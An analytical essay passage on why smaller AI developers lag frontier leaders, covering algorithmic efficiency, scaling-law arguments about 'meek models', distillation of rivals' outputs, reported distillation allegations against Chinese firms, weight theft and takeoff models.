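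Some followers appear to catch up only because the first model at a given level used more compute than it needed. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, though algorithms hadn't improved tenfold in that week. When MIRI dropped Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. The median still describes whichever developer used the least compute at each level, and a particular follower will often be slower.

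### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues measured this after struggling to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scales they found less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

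They then extrapolated their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical size of a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer and "Chinchilla scaling", a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Chinchilla scaling also saves more in larger runs.

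This makes the access effect much weaker for the smallest projects. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Even with chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold gap would take three years to close instead of 20 months. But this figure comes from training runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times smaller than GPT-3's, so it is weak evidence about a company with a tenth of the leader's compute.

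Such a company can still fall behind when a new design helps more at larger scales. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and switching to a new design is equivalent to having 30 times as much compute for the leader and 8 times as much for the follower. The follower almost reaches the leader's old level at once, but the leader's advantage, measured in compute with the old design, grows from 10-fold to about 38-fold. Unless someone finds another design, the follower can close the gap only by buying more compute or waiting for it to get cheaper.

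Small projects are also less likely to make such discoveries. An algorithm that saves a lot of compute in a large run may look mediocre in a small experiment, or even make the results worse. A project that can only run small experiments may drop the idea or see no reason to copy it.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes scale-dependence to an extreme, with capability *C*, algorithms *A* and training compute *T*:

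*C = min(A, T) × T*

Better algorithms help only a project with enough compute to use them. Suppose *A* is 5, the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. The leader's capability is 50 and the follower's is 1. If *A* doubles, the leader's capability rises to 100 while the follower's stays at 1. The access effect also nearly disappears. However good the algorithms get, a follower needs at least 7.1 units of compute to reach the leader's original capability of 50, which is not much less than the 10 units the leader used.

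It is unclear how closely real projects resemble this. The appendix treats as conclusive the evidence that algorithmic advances have helped more at large scales. Epoch AI finds this claim plausible but is more cautious, because the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. It also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

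If data is the main cause, a small project may benefit more than the LSTM experiments suggest, provided it can get the data. The data could be expensive, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and a comparison of compute budgets leaves out this cost.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they were scaling up. If so, slower growth in compute might push researchers towards methods that work on smaller budgets, which would also benefit followers.

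## Diminishing returns and whether the performance gap closes

A leader that keeps raising its budget gets further ahead in compute, but each tenfold increase improves its model less than the last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that because of these diminishing returns, even a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage in capability. They call models trained on a small, fixed budget "meek models."

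### The loss curve and its peak

The argument starts from a scaling law for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A lower loss is better. The law is

*L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

where *C* is effective training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

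The leader and the follower each start by spending $1,000 on a model, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the leader increases its spending 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (a 1.4-fold gain each year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the follower's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

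Both start with a reducible loss of 0.85. If *gF* and *gL* are the continuous growth rates of the follower and the leader, the difference between their losses after *t* years is

*ΔL = 0.85 × (e^(−0.155 × gF × t) − e^(−0.155 × gL × t))*

The difference is zero at the start, because the budgets are equal, and it goes back towards zero later, because both terms die away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

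*t = ln(gL/gF) / (0.155 × (gL − gF))*

Here *gL* is 2.65 and *gF* is 1.37, so the gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years. At that point the follower's reducible loss is 0.42 and the leader's is 0.22, and both are falling by about 0.09 a year. From then on the follower improves faster because it has more loss left to remove. Thompson's slides, also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, describe the turning point in the same way.

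The date when the gap peaks is sensitive to the exponent. With an older scaling law's exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the formula gives about 9 years, though the paper says about 10. Murray's MIT Sloan article, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, says the gap peaks after roughly five years, which would need an exponent of about 0.10. The gap narrows fastest at twice the peak time, or 6.7 years for an exponent of 0.155. This is the inflection point, though the paper uses that term for the peak.

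Real leaders and followers don't start with equal budgets. The formula can be rearranged to give the compute gap at the peak instead of the date:

*R = (gL/gF)^(1/0.155)*

The leader's advantage in loss peaks when its training budget is about 70 times the follower's, whatever the starting budgets. A leader that starts tenfold ahead therefore reaches the peak after a year and a half, and the advantage of one that starts more than 70-fold ahead shrinks from the first day. This fits a remark in *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that the biggest advantages of models with huge training budgets may already have arrived. With the older exponent, however, the gap at the peak is about 110,000-fold, and many leaders would not yet have reached their biggest advantage.

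### What happens to the lag

The loss difference alone does not show the whole gap, so the next table also applies the paper's equations to the compute gap and the look-back lag. The paper does not report these figures, which follow from its equations by arithmetic.

| Years from the start | Compute gap (*R*) | Difference in loss | Look-back lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
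| 5 | 600 | 0.19 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 370,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 130 billion | 0.01 | 9.7 years |

The follower falls behind by another 0.48 years every year, as the formula for unequal growth rates implies, and the compute gap grows without limit. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level grows even faster, by 0.94 years a year. The two projects therefore converge in loss but diverge on every other measure in the table, so the closing gap in loss does not mean that followers will soon be right behind the leader.

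The last row can't happen, because by year 20 the leader would be spending about $130 trillion on a training run, more than the world produces in a year. A leader that starts at $100 million would reach that level in about 11 years. The leader's spending growth has to slow at some point, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that this makes little difference to the loss gap. If the leader's budget stops growing after five years, the difference in loss at year ten is 0.064 instead of 0.088. But the slowdown has a large effect on the lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which stays at 4.7 years instead of doubling to 9.4.

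### From loss to tasks

Loss is a strange thing to care about, so the paper translates it into other terms. One translation asks how much text a reader needs to see before deciding which of two models predicts it better. For a perfect statistical reader who accepts an error rate of *q*, the expected number of tokens is

*N = (1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q) / ΔL*

With a 5% error rate, telling the models apart takes about 13 tokens at the peak of the loss gap, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. A human reader would need more, and the paper allows for this by multiplying the number by a constant. Either way, the models get harder to tell apart on ordinary text.

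Results on tests are less even. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to religion, scores level off near the maximum however much compute developers use. A richer developer can pull well ahead while scores are still rising, but the follower eventually reaches the same ceiling.

Longer tasks delay this convergence. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same research group, treat an answer as *T* tokens that must all be right. If errors are independent and the reducible loss is *L*, the chance of success is

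*success rate = e^(−L × T)*

Putting the two projects' losses into this formula gives the following success rates.

| Years from the start | 10 tokens: follower | 10 tokens: leader | 100 tokens: follower | 100 tokens: leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 36% | 87% | 0% | 25% |
| 15 | 70% | 98% | 3% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.8% | 29% | 98% |

The performance gap is widest after about nine years on the short task, at 53 percentage points, and after 16 or 17 years on the long one, at 83 points. The loss gap peaks after 3.3 years in both cases. Real errors aren't independent, since a model can notice a mistake and fix it, so the dates mean little. But the direction seems right to me, though only for tasks that need many correct steps in a row. On those tasks, the difference in results can be large and keep growing for a long time while the difference in loss is small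 and shrinking.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

At year 20 the follower is only about 11 points behind the leader on the ten-token task, yet it fails about 50 times as often. Fogelson and colleagues build their paper around such pairs of measures. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between leader and follower eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Any performance measure with a ceiling is meek, provided that more compute never makes performance worse. Both projects keep improving, but neither can pass the ceiling, so their performance converges. The proof takes a few lines and holds regardless of what the test covers.

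If a measure has no ceiling, whether the gap closes depends on how quickly the measure rises with compute. The follower catches up only if the measure rises more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. If two projects' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithms of their compute grow linearly, and the ratio between those logarithms settles at *gL*/*gF*. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that rises in step with log log *C* keeps a fixed gap forever. The condition for catching up also assumes that the measure grows reasonably smoothly.

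Very few unbounded measures rise that slowly. The capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises with the logarithm of compute, so a leader whose investment grows 3.6-fold a year would add about 0.22 to its lead every year. The benchmark results behind that score all have ceilings, so the gap would close on each benchmark.

Reliability works the same way. Engineers measure it in "nines". A system that fails once in 100 attempts has two nines, and one that fails once in 1,000 has three. With the loss curve above, the leader gains an extra nine over the follower about every 12 years. An extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Users wouldn't notice the difference in an app that suggests restaurants, but it matters for software that runs unattended and makes thousands of decisions a day.

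Another example is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, the longest task it can finish with probability *q* is

*n ≈ −ln(q) / ε*

A model that makes one error in 100 steps can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one that makes one error in 1,000 can finish a task of about 690 steps half the time. As a model's error rate approaches zero, the length of task it can finish grows without limit.

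Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon doubles about every seven months. They assume that both projects were at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and use slightly newer growth rates, under which the follower advances at about 0.55 times the leader's pace. Its lag then grows by 0.45 years a year, close to the 0.48 above. With their constants, the leader's horizon is about 320 hours at the start of 2030 and the follower's is 8 hours. On one-hour tasks, the leader succeeds 99% of the time and the follower 86%. Five years later, the follower has almost caught up on one-hour tasks, succeeding 99% of the time, but its horizon is about 220 hours, compared with about 120,000 hours for the leader, or some 60 years of full-time work. The researchers call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts.

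Programmers who check an AI's work every hour will eventually see no difference between the leader's model and the follower's, but those who want to hand over increasingly long projects will keep paying for the leader's.

### Rivals and thresholds

Competition can keep a gap open even where the underlying measure has a ceiling. Any modern phone can beat the world chess champion, so against a human opponent cheap chess programs have caught up. Against each other, the programs still differ. A common model of such contests gives each player a strength, and player A's chance of beating player B is

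*A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)*

Experiments with several board games found that strength rises as a power of training compute. If it rises with the square root, the leader wins 91% of games with a 100-fold compute gap and 99% with a 10,000-fold gap. Both players can be nearly unbeatable for a human while the contest between them becomes increasingly one-sided. The leader's advantage runs out if both players get near a perfect strategy, or if most games between strong players are draws. A market or a war has no obvious perfect strategy, so the board-game evidence gives only weak grounds for expecting the advantage to run out there.

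Fogelson and colleagues' framework excludes winner-takes-all contests, such as a government contract that goes to the best model, because the reward depends on both projects' models, not just one.

For a dangerous capability, by contrast, further improvement may add little danger once a model is reliable enough, for example at guiding a novice through making a weapon. In that case the follower eventually becomes as dangerous as the leader, and limits on its compute delay when that happens. If the capability needs 1,000 times the starting effective compute, the leader in the meek-models example reaches it after 2.6 years and the follower after 5.1. If it needs a million times as much, they take 5.2 and 10.1 years. The delay therefore grows from about two and a half years to almost five, although the two models' scores are supposed to be converging on any test with a ceiling.

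Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the time this leaves for building safeguards a "governance window", and add that it also allows a small group to accumulate power. Any developer, safe or not, could lengthen the window by investing more.

### Spending more when the model is used

A developer can also spend compute on *inference*, which means running a finished model. Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem several times, usually improves its answers. As prices fall, the follower can buy more inference each year with a fixed budget, but the leader benefits from the same lower prices and also has a growing budget.

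With repeated attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, researchers have found that the success rate often follows

*ln(success rate) = a × k^b*

where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are negative. Take *a* as −2 and *b* as −0.5. One attempt succeeds 14% of the time, 100 attempts succeed 82% of the time, and 10,000 attempts 98%. The first hundredfold increase adds 68 points and the next adds only 16. A success rate has a ceiling, so the leader's advantage from extra attempts disappears in the end.

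This covers compute spent on a single task. A leader with ten times the inference budget could instead do ten times as many tasks with the same effort on each, so diminishing returns on one task wouldn't matter. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic value this would have, and what happens when training and inference budgets grow together. These are large omissions for takeoff, because a project that uses AI to do research would want to run many copies.

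### The evidence and its limits

The case for convergence rests mostly on the equations, because there is little evidence from real models. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tracks commercially available models, those with a fixed inference budget have been rapidly catching up with the best. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes these data as suggestive but sparse. They also cover inference budgets rather than training budgets, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. The paper's comparison of training budgets would be a better test, but the paper describes it as inconclusive.

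The equations describe a model that learns to imitate a fixed body of text. Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their result holds for these methods, because what a model learns then matters as well as how well it learns. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to small models and estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. If the share keeps rising with size, the loss curve will describe a shrinking share of the leader's training compute.

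That doesn't guarantee the leader an advantage. If the reward is the share of problems solved, it can't exceed 100%, so the argument about bounded measures applies again. The leader keeps an advantage only if there are always harder problems that someone will pay to have solved.

A small difference in average loss can also hide a whole skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't do arithmetic gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and a model that can do arithmetic gives it nearly 100%. Their average losses differ by only about 0.005, which is less than half the gap in the table at year 20. The leader's remaining advantage hardly matters if it is spread evenly over all text, but it could matter more than all of its earlier advantage if it is concentrated in a few tokens that require a new ability.

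The assumption most likely to understate the follower's disadvantage is that both projects benefit equally from better algorithms. The small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a slow rate of improvement, 1.5-fold a year. If the follower's algorithms improve only at that rate, the loss gap peaks after 4.3 years at 0.37, almost twice the peak in the original example. The lag then grows by 0.72 years a year. This is a pessimistic case, because $1,000 already buys far more compute than those experiments used.

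Secrecy has a similar effect, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that it could weaken the main force behind convergence. They correctly point out that bounded measures still converge as long as some shared progress continues, however slowly. But at a tenth of the speed, the follower would take ten times as long to reach any given level.

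## Copying methods, training on a rival's outputs and obtaining its weights

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can improve faster than its budget would suggest by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, training on the outputs of the leader's models, or obtaining those models' weights. These approaches narrow the lead only if they help the follower more than the leader, because a method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI applies this test to the first three approaches.

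The test is easy to write down. If some channel multiplies the follower's effective compute by *mF* and the leader's by *mL*, then

*effective gap = R / m*, where *m = mF / mL*

A method that makes both projects four times as efficient has an *m* of 1 and leaves their relative positions unchanged. If a method makes the follower six times as efficient and the leader only twice as efficient, *m* is 3, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had three-tenths.

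### Inventing and reproducing methods

Inventing new methods is the only one of Epoch AI's three channels that could take a follower past the leader. A shortage of compute gives researchers a reason to look for ways to use less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, invented a more efficient form of the transformer's attention mechanism and a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning. A leader may be more cautious because its training runs are many times larger, so a risky idea that fails wastes many times more money.

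But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Leaders also pay better. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concedes that none of these may have needed much compute to discover, but the companies with the most compute still discovered them first. So *m* is probably no higher than 1 for invention, and it is lower for methods that save more in larger runs.

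Copying someone else's method looks more promising, since research costs are the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit. Methods spread through the leaks and job changes already mentioned, and researchers can also reconstruct a good deal from public information. Knowing that a result is achievable also justifies assigning a whole team to reproduce it.

The best-documented case is the copying of AlphaFold 2, the successor to the protein-structure model mentioned earlier. AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of its competitors when Google DeepMind unveiled it. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing the rough outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted structure matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates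 that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹, so the academics got fairly close with roughly half the compute. Nobody knows how much of the ten-point gap more compute would have closed.

Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several other companies followed within months of OpenAI announcing o1, the first such model. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little extra compute on the reasoning. DeepSeek also had efficient methods of its own before o1 appeared, so the tenfold difference can't be read as the saving from copying. Leaders copy just as fast. Epoch AI has heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement.

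Economists who study knowledge spillovers between firms have found effects well short of tenfold. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If this relationship held for a tenfold increase in the others' research spending, the firm's value would rise 1.6- to 2-fold. Market value is a poor stand-in for effective compute, so this is only a hint about the size of *m*.

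Copying also takes time. A follower that understood the leader's new method on the day of release would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months. If the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, it nearly doubles in those three months. In practice the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could take finished methods from others.

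The larger problem for followers is that leaders can copy ideas too. Leaders read the academic literature and can study any open model that a follower publishes. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but many more leave universities, which have very little compute, for companies that have a lot. Epoch AI therefore doubts that reproduction favours the follower by much.

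### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation passes the test more clearly. A follower can have the leader's model answer many questions, then train its own model on the answers. The leader has no stronger model to learn from. It can distil its own models into smaller ones, and in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic's head of threat research says the company has seen improvements from doing so. But this mostly makes the leader's existing abilities cheaper to sell.

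How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the benchmark. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This reduced the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but only a few-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI reports the scores by model size, which show where distillation starts to fail. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and "active" parameters are those the model uses for each token.

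| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH scores alone understate how far the smaller models fall behind their teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model, with a fifth of the teacher's active parameters, scores nearly as well as the teacher on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model's GPQA Diamond score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

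Broader comparisons point to several-fold reductions in training tokens or parameters from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on a range of tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, particularly those that require remembering facts.

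From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. An *m* of 3 to 5 is a reasonable way to model this, though Epoch AI doesn't give a range. A follower could do much better if it cares about only one narrow skill, but it will struggle to match everything the leader's model can do if its own model is too small. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it on all tasks.

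A follower that trains on a rival's outputs usually still has to let its model learn from its own trial and error if the model is to reason well in many settings. This means building practice environments and paying for large-scale reinforcement learning. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on ordinary work, so test scores could understate the follower's lag.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

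Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens (some 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each). If Anthropic's accusations are right, several Chinese companies have collected far more tokens than that from its Claude models, which it doesn't offer commercially in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first accusation in February, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to acquire its skill at coding, using software tools and completing multi-step tasks. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns, some much larger,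 by seven Chinese developers. The table converts some of the claimed exchanges into tokens, using the figure of 10,000 per exchange that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

| Company | When | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
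| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 120 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

These volumes indicate how much text the companies could have obtained, but they are weak evidence of how much it improved their models. Some of the exchanges began as requests from the companies' own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded such requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. However, Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that limit their supply of chips.

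The accused companies have said very little. CNN asked all three for comment in February, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) included no reply from them. OpenAI had made similar allegations that month, telling a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and DeepSeek had not commented on those either. In September, according to NDTV Profit, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no "factual or legal basis".

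A separate dispute concerns Kimi K3, the large open model that Moonshot launched in July 2026. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no good evidence for this, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. There was some circumstantial evidence, since K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research analysed (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*), but a model could pick up that habit from Claude's writing on the public web. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained advanced Nvidia chips despite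 US export controls. If so, some of K3's strength came from compute, which makes K3 a poor guide to what distillation can do alone.

The evidence makes it likely that followers are training on leaders' outputs at scale, but how much they benefit is about as uncertain as it was in Epoch AI's essay. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower already set up to distil can therefore start distilling the leader's latest release almost immediately, so getting started adds little to its lag.

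### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Suppose the leader's sixth model helps build its seventh, and the seventh helps build the eighth. Once the leader sells access to the eighth, a fast follower can use it to build a ninth without having done the research behind the seventh and eighth. If this works, a leader that automates its own research also speeds up everyone who can buy access to its models, so automating early does not guarantee a lasting lead.

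Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba, besides distilling Claude, used it to develop Alibaba's training infrastructure, build reinforcement learning environments and work on the design of new models.

The argument is strongest when research is most of the cost of making a model. The follower still has to train the ninth model on its own chips, and with a tenth of the leader's compute, its version will be weaker. The leader also gets to use the eighth model before anyone else. If it keeps a model in-house for six months while its effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, its effective compute will already be 3.7 times that model's level on the day of release. At the 1,000-fold annual growth that some forecasters expect during takeoff, it would be more than 30 times that level.

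A leader could go further and never release its best general model. It could instead sell weaker models, models very capable in one narrow field, or finished products made by its AI. It could also release the model but limit how much anyone can use it. Most leading developers also forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs, but that rule is hard to enforce. When Anthropic banned almost 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to other accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* expresses doubt that the United States can stop the practice.

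Limiting how much each account can use a model would hinder a follower that wants to run it as AI researchers more than one that wants its outputs as training data. Lawfare's article describes an earlier stage of the alleged Alibaba campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The 4 billion tokens used to distil R1, spread over the same number of accounts, would be 160,000 tokens each. A limit low enough to prevent this would drive away ordinary customers. Running thousands of AI researchers around the clock takes far more tokens, so a limit that ordinary customers would accept could still restrict it.

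Withholding a model from public release appears to work better, on the limited evidence from 2026. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and it reports seeing no attempts to distil either. All the attacks it found were on models that anyone could buy, although it mentions one distillation case involving "Fable or Mythos-class models", which was presumably about Fable. Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed, and a rival could still learn something from a customer who has access.

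Restricting access to a model costs the leader revenue, and it protects the lead only if other developers at a similar level do the same. If the second-best company sells a model that is almost as good, followers can train on that model's outputs instead. The best model on sale therefore matters more to them than the best model in existence. If every leading developer kept its newest systems in-house during a takeoff, followers would have only older models to learn from.

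### Adding copying to the lag formula

With equal growth rates, replacing *R* by *R*/*m* in the earlier formula gives

*lag = (ln(R) − ln(m)) / g*

The next table shows the result in months when effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

| Compute gap | No advantage from copying (*m* = 1) | *m* = 3 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 21 | 16 | 14 |

An *m* of 3 shortens the lag by five months whatever the compute gap. That is half the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, but less than a quarter for one with a hundredth. For distillation, *m* can't be larger than *R*, because the formula would then put the follower ahead of the leader, which distillation alone can't do.

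A constant *m* also gives the follower only a one-time gain. If the leader's compute grows sevenfold a year and the follower's fivefold, as in the earlier example, the gap widens 1.4-fold a year. Starting to distil with an *m* of 3 would offset a little over three years of that widening, after which the follower would be as far behind in effective compute as before. To stop the gap from widening further, *m* would have to keep rising, but the usual advantages of catching up fade near the frontier.

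Methods that reach the follower late need a separate term. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate *a* and the follower gets each improvement *d* years after the leader, its algorithms are always worse by a factor of e^(ad). The lag becomes

*lag = (ln(R) − ln(m) + a × d) / g*

If efficiency grows threefold a year and effective compute grows 13.5-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 11 months without copying. With an *m* of 3, copying cuts that lag by about five months, but getting the methods six months late adds back about two and a half, leaving a lag of about eight months.

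When a faster takeoff comes mostly from better algorithms, a follower gains more from learning about them sooner than from copying the leader's outputs more efficiently. Suppose effective compute grows 1,000-fold a year, with training compute still growing 4.5-fold and better algorithms supplying the rest. The tenfold compute gap alone would put the follower four months behind. Distillation would cut that lag by less than two months, while the same six-month delay in learning new methods would add almost five, for a total of nearly seven months. Secrecy therefore becomes more valuable to the leader.

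A follower that learns an ability from one particular model must still wait for that model's release and then train, which sets a minimum lag. If the leader holds the model back for two months and the follower's training takes three, the follower is at least five months behind on that ability, even where the table gives a lag of three months.

### Released and stolen weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's permission. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can charge for use, watch for misuse and cut users off. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. They also expect rival companies, states and even major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable models. A successful theft would undo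 a leader's decision to keep a model in-house.

Obtaining the weights of the leader's newest model immediately removes the follower's lag, even if the follower could not have trained the model itself. But the lag then grows again as the leader keeps improving. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute steals the leader's newest model, and both keep increasing their compute 13.5-fold a year. After six months, the stolen model is six months out of date. The follower's own training runs take 11 months to reach the stolen model's level, and by then the follower is 11 months behind, as it was before the theft.

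The follower could slow this down by training the stolen model further. Even a full run on the follower's compute budget would add only a tenth of the compute used to train the original, but well-chosen training can improve particular skills a lot. The follower could also use the stolen model to write training data or do research, and no company could limit its access. But the weights don't include the leader's training data or code. If the follower stole those too, it would learn the leader's methods immediately.

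A follower that obtains a model's weights, through release or theft, still needs chips to run it. Even with its own model K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of launch because it was short of compute, The Insider reported. If a leader can run 100,000 copies of a model and a follower has a tenth of the computing power, the follower can run about 10,000 copies from the same weights. Pilz and colleagues argue that in defence, the side that can run many more copies may keep a substantial advantage even when both sides have equally good models. Stolen weights can therefore close the gap in what one copy can do while leaving a tenfold gap in the total work done by all the copies, including work on the next model.

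## Takeoff models of the leading project, and where a follower fits in

The lag formulas need a growth rate for effective compute, which so far has come from past trends or guesses. Takeoff models are attempts to predict this rate. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) predicts it for the project with the world's largest training run. In the model, the rate rises as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

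### The loop in Davidson's model

Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

*effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run*

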